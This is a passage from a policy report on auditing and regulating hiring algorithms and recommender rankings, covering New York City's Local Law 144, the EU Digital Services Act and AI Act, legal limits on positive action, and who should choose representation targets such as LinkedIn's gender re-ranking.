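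In the same month as the state's audit, the city council passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithms affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study. The council has not used the audit to rewrite Local Law 144.

### What the law misses in a ranking

Whether the law applies can depend on how the employer describes its own decisions. For example, the law applies if a company gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and gives experience and a writing sample 30 percent each. It no longer applies if the company cuts the score to 30 percent and raises experience to 40, even though the tool ranks the applicants exactly as before. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer uses it.

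The law covers only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. DCWP's guidance exempts software that searches a résumé bank, contacts possible candidates or invites applications. The law therefore does not cover a recruiter's use of LinkedIn to find people who have not applied, or a system that decides who sees a job ad.

An audit of a covered tool may pool data from many employers and many kinds of jobs, which can hide large differences. In the example below, 100 men and 100 women apply for each job.

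| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Office | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues found this problem in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when the team examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black job seekers.

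Most of these applications came from outside New York, and about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race, so the study doesn't measure bias in the city. It does show that a vendor can pass the four-fifths rule on pooled data while many of its customers fail it. DCWP's worked example also pools applicants from several employers, and its guidance allows this even if the employers were filling different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately.

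The audit also ignores the order of the list. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the top 20 could all be men, and an employer that interviews only 20 people might interview no women. LinkedIn's skew measures would show this imbalance. An auditor who has the scores could also calculate each group's share of the top 20, but the law doesn't require it.

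### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters can defend the law as a first attempt. One auditor called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Other auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led companies to document their software and given staff a reason to discuss it. Wright and colleagues are critical of the law, but think it is most likely to help by making employers pause and measure what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

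That employer's decision may not have reduced discrimination, since nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. For the same reason, an applicant who finds an audit can't tell whether a person would have treated them more fairly than the software.

As a first step, the law should at least give lawmakers the facts they need to take the next one, and it has done this poorly. The city has no central register of audits, nobody knows how many there should be, and employers with low ratios have the most reason to keep their audits private. After more than three years of enforcement, the published audits cannot show whether hiring software in New York has become more or less fair.

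Drawing on experience with the law, Wright and colleagues recommend a common register and a standard format, and suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would bring the law closer to setting a target, with applicants as the baseline. It would also reduce the advantage of not publishing an audit, but only if DCWP could find the employers that don't publish.

Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and requires employers to give notice that they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt. New York City's own human rights law already banned discrimination in hiring. Local Law 144 added a requirement to publish an audit, but most of the employers that researchers checked had not posted one.

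## The European Union's rules on recommender audits and researcher access

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce discrimination in their systems, but lets them decide how to measure it. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, specifies the ratio an auditor must calculate but not what an employer must do about the result. The DSA also gives researchers a legal route to a company's internal data. The outside auditors of LinkedIn and Meta did not have such a route.

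The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twenty-five services had to undergo a yearly audit in 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). They included LinkedIn, Pinterest, Facebook, Instagram and Google Search.

### What the Act requires

| Article | What the platform must do | What an outsider might learn about a representation target |
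|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems | Whether group shares affect the order |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including discrimination | Whether the company sees a gap between groups as a risk |
| 35 | Take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks | Whether it re-ranks results in response |
| 37 | Pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year | Whether the auditor accepted the company's account |
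| 40 | Give data to approved researchers | Possibly the target, the pool and the results |

The Digital Services Act counts ordered search results as the output of a recommender system. Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must list the most significant ranking criteria and explain their relative importance. LinkedIn could probably comply by stating that it considers skills and location and adjusts results for gender balance. Readers would then know that a target exists, but not whether it is 20 or 50 percent.

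Article 38 adds that users must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB, the EU's board of privacy regulators, tells platforms to present the options equally and to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has profiling switched off. This gives some control to users but none to the people who appear in the results. The EDPB also leaves open the possibility that showing someone particular content is an automated "decision" under EU privacy law, if the consequences are serious enough. A system that keeps job ads from someone looking for work might qualify.

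Zalando, an online fashion shop covered by the Digital Services Act, quotes Article 34's categories of risk in its risk assessment. One is harm to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers characteristics including sex, race and age. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that the Act gives examples of systemic risk but no clear definition. A shortage of women in search results could count as such a risk. But the Act sets no baseline, share or tolerance, so a company can comply with Article 34 without setting a representation target.

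A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, urges platforms to involve representatives of the groups their services may affect, but it does not create a duty by itself. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing these risks, would also count people who rarely or never use a platform but whom it still affects. For LinkedIn, these might include job seekers without a profile, whom recruiters searching there will never find.

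### LinkedIn's and Pinterest's filings

LinkedIn and Pinterest have published risk reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* keeps copies and tracks later changes, which makes it harder for a company to rewrite an old assessment unnoticed. LinkedIn lists outside audits for 2023–24 and 2024–25. Deloitte did LinkedIn's first audit, and EY did Pinterest's.

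KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, compared the 23 audit reports available for 2025. Nineteen platforms received a negative overall opinion. Only Snapchat and Stripchat received a better one, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the European Commission was still investigating them. LinkedIn and Pinterest were therefore among the 19.

A platform can get a negative overall opinion for a few failures, so the overall opinions make compliance look worse than it is. Only 6 percent of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, and none of those concerned the recommender rules in Articles 27 and 38. KPMG nevertheless thinks platforms disclose too little about how they weight their parameters. None of these opinions covers whether women get their share of a recruiter's results, because no article requires that.

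The risk reports can be just as hard to interpret. LinkedIn's first report had fewer than 40 pages, while Snapchat's had more than 200, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. In a separate filing on disinformation, LinkedIn says it rated the remaining risks to civic discourse, public health and public security as "Low", but these ratings do not cover discrimination.

A one-point difference in a score can change a risk rating. ECNL (2026), a European legal nonprofit, quotes X as calculating risk from probability and severity. Suppose a company scores each from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and calls anything below 8 a low risk. If its staff score the underrepresentation of women at 3 for probability and 2 for severity, the result is 6, a low risk. Raising severity to 3 makes the result 9, and the company has to consider doing more. Women looking for work could help judge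 how severe the harm is, which is a practical reason to consult them.

ECNL, which did not review LinkedIn or Pinterest, found that TikTok had rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without explaining how it reached that rating. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* summarizes ECNL's wider complaints, which include vague statements of risk, too little attention to fundamental rights, and missing or irrelevant data. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which did cover LinkedIn, found no substantive change between the first two published rounds in how platforms handled risks to elections and civic discourse.

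Regulators could make up for some of this by comparing companies. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and what platforms do about them. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board's first overview mostly compiled other people's material without evaluating it.

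### Auditing a platform against its own standard

The main criticism of the yearly audits is that a platform writes much of the standard it has to meet. For example, an assurance report on Zalando lists the company's responsibilities as including the interpretation of ambiguous requirements and the development of benchmarks where needed.

A platform could interpret the duty to assess discrimination as a requirement for its legal and product teams to meet once a year, discuss the risk and record a rating. An auditor could then read the minutes, confirm that the meeting took place and give a positive opinion without looking at any search results. By contrast, when Guidehouse reviewed Meta's housing ads, it had percentages to check against, which Meta had agreed with the Justice Department.

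A defender of the system could argue that someone has to interpret the law, because the same articles cover clothing shops, social networks and search engines. Auditors have also issued 19 negative opinions, so they are clearly willing to criticize their clients. An auditor's approval does not bind the Commission. According to KPMG, the Commission has sent platforms 58 requests for information, most often about systemic risk, and has opened 15 investigations as a result.

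The pattern of failures partly supports the critics. The most commonly failed rule requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions about content they reported and tell them how to appeal. Forty-three percent of the audit reports included a negative opinion on it. An auditor can check that rule by comparing notices and dates. The articles on systemic risk drew an unusually high number of positive opinions with comments, which KPMG attributes to the broad and subjective interpretation of those articles. For several social media platforms, the auditors could not reach a conclusion on the systemic risk articles.

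The lack of negative opinions on recommenders may mean that auditors were too lenient, or just that publishing a description of a ranking system is easy. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studied the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, proposes testing the algorithms themselves. For a recruiter search, this could mean running standard queries and measuring skew against a stated baseline.

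The EU could also set more of the audit standard. A code of conduct on hate speech came within the scope of the audits in 2025, so auditors now test platforms against commitments that no company wrote alone. A similar code could require platforms to report their skew against several baselines. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) similarly argues that consistent, reliable metrics would considerably strengthen the risk assessments.

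Even weak reports may be better than none. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, calls them rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks their platforms may pose. LinkedIn has no comparable reporting duty to American job seekers.

### Requesting ranking data by group

Article 40 gives researchers one route to public data, such as posts anyone can see, and another to non-public data. The non-public data includes recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center. Only the second route could reveal the pool of candidates behind a recruiter's search results.

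To use the second route, a researcher applies through an EU website to a national regulator. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications for LinkedIn data because LinkedIn's European company is Irish. The regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that researchers must show that they and their project meet the Act's conditions. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, these conditions include disclosing their funding, committing to publish their results, and asking only for data that is necessary and proportionate.

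If the regulator approves the application, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.

A study of recruiter search could ask for a random sample of 10,000 searches for jobs in Germany. For each search, LinkedIn would supply:

- the number of women and men retrieved
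- the target share, if there was one
- the number of women and men in the top 25, 50 and 100 places

The researcher would also need the current re-ranking rule and an explanation of how LinkedIn assigns gender. None of this requires a candidate's name or the scoring model, which should weaken objections about privacy and trade secrets. The application would present the study as a test of the risk of discrimination in the EU.

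A sample of 10,000 searches could detect a shortfall of a few percent, which the independent audit of LinkedIn could not. In that audit, women's skew varied so much across the 38 specific queries that its average had a standard error of about 0.06. With 10,000 equally varied searches, the standard error would be about 0.004.

LinkedIn might still object that Recruiter, which it sells to employers, is not part of the service the Act covers. A researcher could avoid that argument by studying the feed or the job recommendations that members see. LinkedIn might be unable to provide results by race, however, because it may not hold that data for its European members.

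Platforms must publish catalogues of the data that researchers can request, but they can edit these pages at any time without recording the change. GESIS, a German social science institute, therefore monitors the catalogues of 25 platforms, including LinkedIn and Pinterest, and saves dated copies.

### What researchers have obtained so far

The route to internal data opened in October 2025. By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In March, a researcher had published an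 account of a rejected application in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

Even public data can be hard to get. LinkedIn runs a trial access program for researchers, but *LinkedIn*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, reports that the group sent a test application and got no response. NetLab UFRJ's *Pinterest* reports that Pinterest offers prepared datasets to selected researchers on its own conditions. If the company chooses both the researchers and the data, it has some control over what they can find.

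Enforcement so far has concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress.

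Researchers do not always have to wait for the Commission to act, because they can go to court themselves. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes how a Berlin court ordered X in February 2026 to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International quota-free access to the platform's public data until the end of June. The group wanted to study risks ahead of the Hungarian elections. However, a company will probably fight harder to protect its internal ranking records than posts that anyone can read.

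### Complaints about LinkedIn

Civil society groups got LinkedIn to change an advertising practice without any internal data. LinkedIn used to let advertisers target members by the names of the groups they had joined, which could reveal their race, sexuality or political opinions. EDRi and three other organizations complained to the Commission in February 2024, and LinkedIn ended the practice in Europe that June, according to Agence Europe's *LinkedIn limits its advertising targeting as a result of a DSA complaint* (2024). The complainants could cite a clear rule, the Act's ban on ads that use profiling based on sensitive data.

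A complaint about how candidates are ranked is less straightforward. AlgorithmWatch's *LinkedIn automatically rates “out-of-country” candidates as “not fit” in job applications* describes a reporter's search for an authority that would act on this feature. A spokesperson for the European Labour Authority said that EU rules on equal help for job seekers from other member states also apply to online platforms. The spokesperson added that the Commission could investigate, but that employment was traditionally a matter for national governments. A German office for EU workers told the reporter that discrimination would be hard to define in this case because companies may decide whom to recruit.

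The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into LinkedIn under the DSA in December 2025. It says the investigation concerns the tools for reporting illegal content, not the ranking of candidates or posts.

### The AI Act and recruitment

The EU's AI Act deals with hiring more directly. College Recruiter's *If LinkedIn uses a defective algorithm that unfairly filters candidates* (2026) quotes a lawyer who explains that the Act classes software that scores job seekers as "high-risk" rather than banning it. The category covers systems for filtering applications, evaluating candidates and placing targeted job ads. New York's law leaves out job ads.

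The AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, document how the system works, keep records and make human oversight possible. It does not set a minimum impact ratio or a representation target. For recruitment systems, the company generally checks its own compliance before selling the product, without an outside auditor. The Digital Services Act (DSA) does require a yearly outside audit, but only for the largest platforms.

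The AI Act also addresses the shortage of demographic data. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act lets the builder of a high-risk system use such data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The company must limit access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, so the exception suits an audit better than a permanent racial target. Sex and age are not on the restricted list, so a company can measure skew by sex or age without this exception, although ordinary privacy rules still apply.

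The duties for high-risk recruitment systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Job seekers or researchers who want to rely on these duties should check the amended timetable first.

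## Who should set the target

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act leave any representation target to the company. Some people would instead give the choice to public authorities, the communities affected, individual users or a randomly selected panel of citizens. Others think nobody should set a target, because they consider it unfair to treat people differently by sex or race.

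### The case for having no target

Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, accepts that two groups may differ in how many of their members are qualified for a job. A hiring system that equalizes results while ignoring this difference must raise some people's scores and lower others' because of their group. Poe says this sacrifices the individual's right to equal treatment. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, appealed to the same principle when it withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action.

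*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) replies that this argument assumes the scores are neutral to begin with. If recruiters have undervalued women, a model trained on their decisions will undervalue them too, and correcting it prevents discrimination rather than giving women a preference. The paper cites a Dutch ruling on the dating app Breeze, which had asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to act.

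The two sides mainly disagree about what causes the gap. Suppose that, of 100 men and 100 women, company records rate 30 men and 20 women as qualified. If biased records explain the whole gap, selecting 30 of each corrects it. If bias hid only four qualified women, then 24 are qualified, and selecting 30 of each includes six women who are not. Weerts and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot show which is true, and that equalizing selection rates may overcorrect. They prefer to fix the measurement, for example by training the model to predict something less biased than past hiring decisions. So their defense of fairness measures gives only limited support to a fixed share.

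Having no target doesn't make the results neutral either. The proportion of women on the first page then depends on the operator's data and scoring model. The objection is also much weaker for pictures, because no applicant loses a job when Pinterest shows a wider range of skin tones.

### What European law allows

EU law generally bans less favorable treatment by sex in hiring and promotion, but lets member states adopt "positive action" to offset a group's disadvantages. In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice considered a man and a woman competing to manage a section of Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board had found them equally qualified. A Bremen law gave the woman priority because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The court ruled such automatic priority unlawful because it aimed at equal representation instead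 of equal opportunity.

Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers. This rule had a "saving clause", which let a man win if reasons specific to him outweighed the woman's priority. The court required an objective assessment of each equally qualified man to determine whether he had such reasons. It reasoned that equally qualified women do not have equal chances because, for example, employers may expect them to take career breaks. France and the United Kingdom had objected that the clause would make no difference in a normal case.

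Weerts and colleagues conclude that an algorithmic preference would have to act only as a tie-breaker, include a saving clause and be proportionate. They suggest that a system might treat scores within 0.05 of each other as tied. In the ten-place example, LinkedIn's algorithm placed a woman ahead of a higher-scoring man four times, with score gaps of 0.04, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.08. Only the first gap would count as a tie, and the algorithm made even that swap automatically.

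But a place in search results only gives a candidate a chance of being considered for a job. Poe notes that in *Badeck* (2000) the court allowed a rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented, because an interview does not decide the outcome. Weerts and colleagues add that the court also accepted a minimum percentage of women based on their share of graduates in each discipline, as long as preference was not automatic. This minimum is close to a representation target with an outside baseline. A recruiter search may be nearer to *Badeck* than to *Kalanke*, although a man moved to the second page could lose his chance of an interview.

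### What American law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by employers and employment agencies, but the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary preferences. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a company reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county agency promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court accepted sex as one factor in the decision and said the right baseline for skilled jobs is people with the relevant skills.

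In both cases, the plan addressed a clear imbalance in jobs traditionally closed to the group it favored, was not meant to maintain a balance permanently, and did not unnecessarily harm other workers. LinkedIn's rule fits these conditions poorly, because it had no end date and applied to every search, whether or not women were scarce in that occupation. The rule protected men as well as women, but Title VII protects individuals, including a man who loses a place because of his sex. Since 1991 the law has also banned altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex when selecting or referring candidates. It is unclear whether a search tool counts as an employment agency, or its relevance score as an employment test.

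The federal government now takes a stricter view than those two decisions. In July 2025 guidance, the Justice Department warned against demographic quotas, "diverse slate" requirements and tie-breaker preferences, according to the law firm FordHarrison. *Marschall* permits that kind of tie-breaker. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, says the guidance also treats race- or sex-based goals for program participation as unlawful.

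On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the disparate-impact rules was unconstitutional. It also rejected the employee-selection guidelines from which New York City took its impact ratio. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office also found the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines unlawful, and the EEOC voted on June 29 to withdraw them.

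The EEOC declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* remain good law, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The law firm Littler points out that the withdrawal of the guidelines doesn't reverse either decision, but that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on them in good faith. In a statement from his office, Congressman Bobby Scott defended the guidelines as clear instructions on when and how employers could address imbalances.

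An executive branch opinion does not bind the courts, so a company could still win a case that the government thinks it should lose. These limits affect re-ranking much more than auditing, because an auditor can measure skew without giving anyone preference.

The legal limits on a target depend partly on who sets it. The U.S. Constitution's equal protection guarantee restricts governments but not private companies. A city that required a racial target would have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was narrowly tailored, while a company that adopted the same target voluntarily would be constrained mainly by civil-rights statutes. Elected officials may have the best claim to choose a target, but they have less legal freedom to choose a racial one than companies do.

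### The operator

The practical argument for letting the operator set the target is that it understands the system and has to keep it working. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks* reports that Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, said at a 2022 panel that platforms make thousands of experimental changes a year. A target that made sense in January could have odd effects by June, and the operator would probably notice first. The operator may also be liable if its results break the law, which is a reason to let it choose how to comply.

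Operators also claim editorial freedom. In a 2012 paper commissioned by Google, the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk compared a search engine's choice of results to a newspaper's choice of stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make protected expressive choices when they apply their own standards to a feed, but it left open what protection applies to a feed that only responds to users' behavior. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that deliberately decides what its pages should look like, and weaker for ranking job candidates or showing housing ads, where discrimination law already limits what a company may do.

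The main objection to letting the operator set the target is that an engineer can know how to reach a target without knowing whether it should be 30 or 50 percent. The operator also has a financial interest in which percentage is chosen. Stray described decisions inside companies as negotiations between teams that track different metrics, and none of those teams has to represent the interests of the people who appear in the results.

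An operator could argue that it will lose customers if it sets a bad target. This is a fair argument for Pinterest, whose users see the results and asked for more representation. It is less convincing for LinkedIn's recruiter search, because employers pay for the tool and a candidate on page five of the results doesn't know the search took place.

### Legislators, regulators and courts

Public authorities can claim a mandate from voters, and they can compel a company to open its records. On the same panel, Taylor Owen of McGill University expected regulators to write codes of practice for algorithms with civil society and researchers. Legal force was useful in the Meta settlement, where the company agreed to exact percentages while the Justice Department could still resume its lawsuit.

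But a government that can require a target can also forbid one. In the United States, federal policy on employment has moved from encouraging some preferences to threatening action against them, although Title VII has not changed. A target that depends on an agency's support may not outlast the next election. Stray was wary of governments for another reason, arguing that they, like platforms, have a biased view of how to regulate these systems.

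Supporters of public control can answer that these reversals are at least public. The EEOC announced its vote, opponents criticized it by name, and courts can still disagree. LinkedIn could drop its re-ranking rule without telling anyone. A legislature could also require companies to publish their baseline and the reasons for it, rather than set a number that soon goes out of date.

### The people affected

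*Recommending With, Not For*, a 2025 paper by researchers at four universities in the United States and the Netherlands, argues that the people who experience a recommender's benefits and harms should help design it. They would help decide whether to build it at all, which data and metrics to use, and whether to launch it. Engineers would contribute their expertise but no longer have the final say.

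The argument rests partly on what users know about their own needs. In interviews, teachers looking for classroom reading said that ordinary search engines often led them to articles behind paywalls. They needed free texts that suited their pupils' interests and reading level, a need that a team measuring clicks could easily miss. The paper also argues on political grounds that "social good" has no neutral definition, so designers who define it alone impose their own values. It distinguishes "power to" use a system's controls from "power over" its design, and calls for people to share power over the design.

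This would be difficult for a representation target. Someone can judge a confusing page by looking at it, but cannot tell from one list, or even many, whether a system gives groups fair exposure. *Recommending With, Not For* acknowledges that non-experts will need better tools for this, and suggests starting with small systems.

Deciding who speaks for a group is a harder problem. Suppose a women's organization approves a target of ten places for women on a page. If all ten go to women under 40, the page meets the target, but older women may feel that the organization did not speak for them. Other women may reject the baseline or not want a target at all.

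In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued that groups sometimes need representatives from among their own members. Shared experience helps when a group mistrusts outsiders, and when its interests on a new issue are not yet clear, because a member can respond to questions that nobody foresaw. Having such representatives can also counter the idea that members of the group are unfit to govern, and make decisions more legitimate to people whom politics has excluded. She weighed these benefits against the risks of treating a group as if its members were all alike, and of holding representatives less accountable because they share voters' background.

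Search rankings fit Mansbridge's second condition well. Few of the students interviewed about recommenders had considered fairness to the people being recommended, so a group may have no settled view for an outsider to report. Mansbridge also distinguished what discussion and voting require. A discussion needs enough members of a group to bring out its different views, and a fair vote needs each interest to have weight in proportion to its numbers, so one woman on a design team meets neither requirement.

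### Consultation without power

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the U.S. housing department on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. It ranks eight forms of participation by how much power citizens get:

| Level | Rungs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation, therapy |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control |

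On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, "therapy" means treating people's complaints as a problem with their attitudes, and "placation" means giving a few of them seats on a board where others can outvote them. A survey or a focus group is tokenism unless something obliges the organizer to act on it. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. It also measures only power, so a group could be on the top rung and still choose a target that is unfair to others.

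Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a system's mistakes participate through work, often without pay or credit, but they don't decide what the system is for. Sloane and colleagues warn that companies can use this involvement for participation-washing.

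In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), Delgado, Yang and colleagues analyzed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of them. The people running a project often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each would play and whether they had to agree. In some public-sector projects, the law already required an AI tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to.

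Projects also relied heavily on stand-ins. One asked educators to think like children instead of involving children. In another, a participant trained a model that would keep voting on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if they changed their mind. Any system like the Pittsburgh food charity's has this problem.

The sample is small and covers only published projects, so it cannot show how most companies behave. But these researchers wanted participation to work, and companies with less interest in it are unlikely to share more power. One interviewee defended limited participation, calling the ideal of full involvement "an absurd argument" because people would have no time left for their lives. That is a good reason not to consult people about every detail, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of one important decision, such as the choice of baseline.

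### Each user

Another way to share power is to let users choose their own ranking. In 2020, a Stanford working group led by Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter and rank a platform's content according to each user's preferences. The group mainly wanted to reduce the platforms' political power, but middleware would also remove the need to agree on a single target, because one service could balance results by sex and another could leave them unadjusted.

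Letting users set the target works best when the choice mostly affects them, as with a filter for makeup pictures. In a recruiter search, the user would be choosing how visible other people are. Owen also warned that full control over feeds can cause unintended harm.

Many people never change a setting, so the default matters a great deal. Suppose women get 20 percent of the places without re-ranking and 30 percent with it, and one recruiter in ten changes the setting. Women then average 21 percent if re-ranking is off by default and 29 percent if it is on. Somebody still has to set that default, even if users can reject the operator's choice, as supporters can reasonably argue they should be able to.

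### A randomly selected panel

A citizens' panel, sometimes called a mini-public, brings together a random sample of people to study an issue, question experts and make recommendations. Stray prefers these panels to having platforms or governments decide. Panelists have no product to sell or election to win, and they learn more about the issue than people answering an ordinary poll.

Meta ran a deliberative forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in December 2022. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries met online over a weekend to discuss how far platform owners should act against bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in members-only spaces. They discussed 56 proposals in small groups, with arguments for and against each, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without taking part in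 the discussions.

Support for giving platforms access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent, and support for acting against the creators of spaces with repeated harassment rose from 57 to 67 percent. But only 43 percent wanted to remove such spaces, so participants did not simply choose the toughest option.

The forum's effect on policy is harder to establish. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) said beforehand that the recommendations would be non-binding. Meta now says that the forum played a direct role in adding "mute assist", a speech-detection tool, to its virtual-reality platform Horizon. But the tool works in public worlds, while the forum concentrated on private ones. Meta doesn't say which proposal led to the tool or whether it would have built it anyway. Mute assist is the only specific product change in Meta's overview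 of its forums, updated in March 2026.

Ovadya (2023), in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*, saw Meta's plan for a second forum as part of a surge of interest in democratic ways to govern AI. BIT, a consultancy that helped run the forums, calls them feasible and says they produce recommendations a company can act on. BIT's assessment supports the method, but not the claim that participants had power. After the October 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. None of the forums Meta lists dealt with representation targets.

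Random selection also has a weakness when the issue concerns a small minority. A minority that makes up 2 percent of the population would have about 126 members in a sample of 6,300. But if the organizers randomly assign people to discussion groups of ten, about 82 percent of those groups will discuss the minority's interests without any of its members present. Organizers can add seats for the people most affected, as Mansbridge's argument suggests, and still count the final vote in proportion to the population.

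For a recruiter search, such a panel could compare forecasts of women's share of the first page of results under several lawful baselines, hear from job seekers and recruiters, and choose a baseline. Engineers would still work out the algorithm and the tolerance. Participants would have delegated power on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation if the operator had promised beforehand to adopt the panel's choice. If it had promised only to publish its reasons for refusing, they would still only be consulted, but outsiders could see what the operator had rejected.
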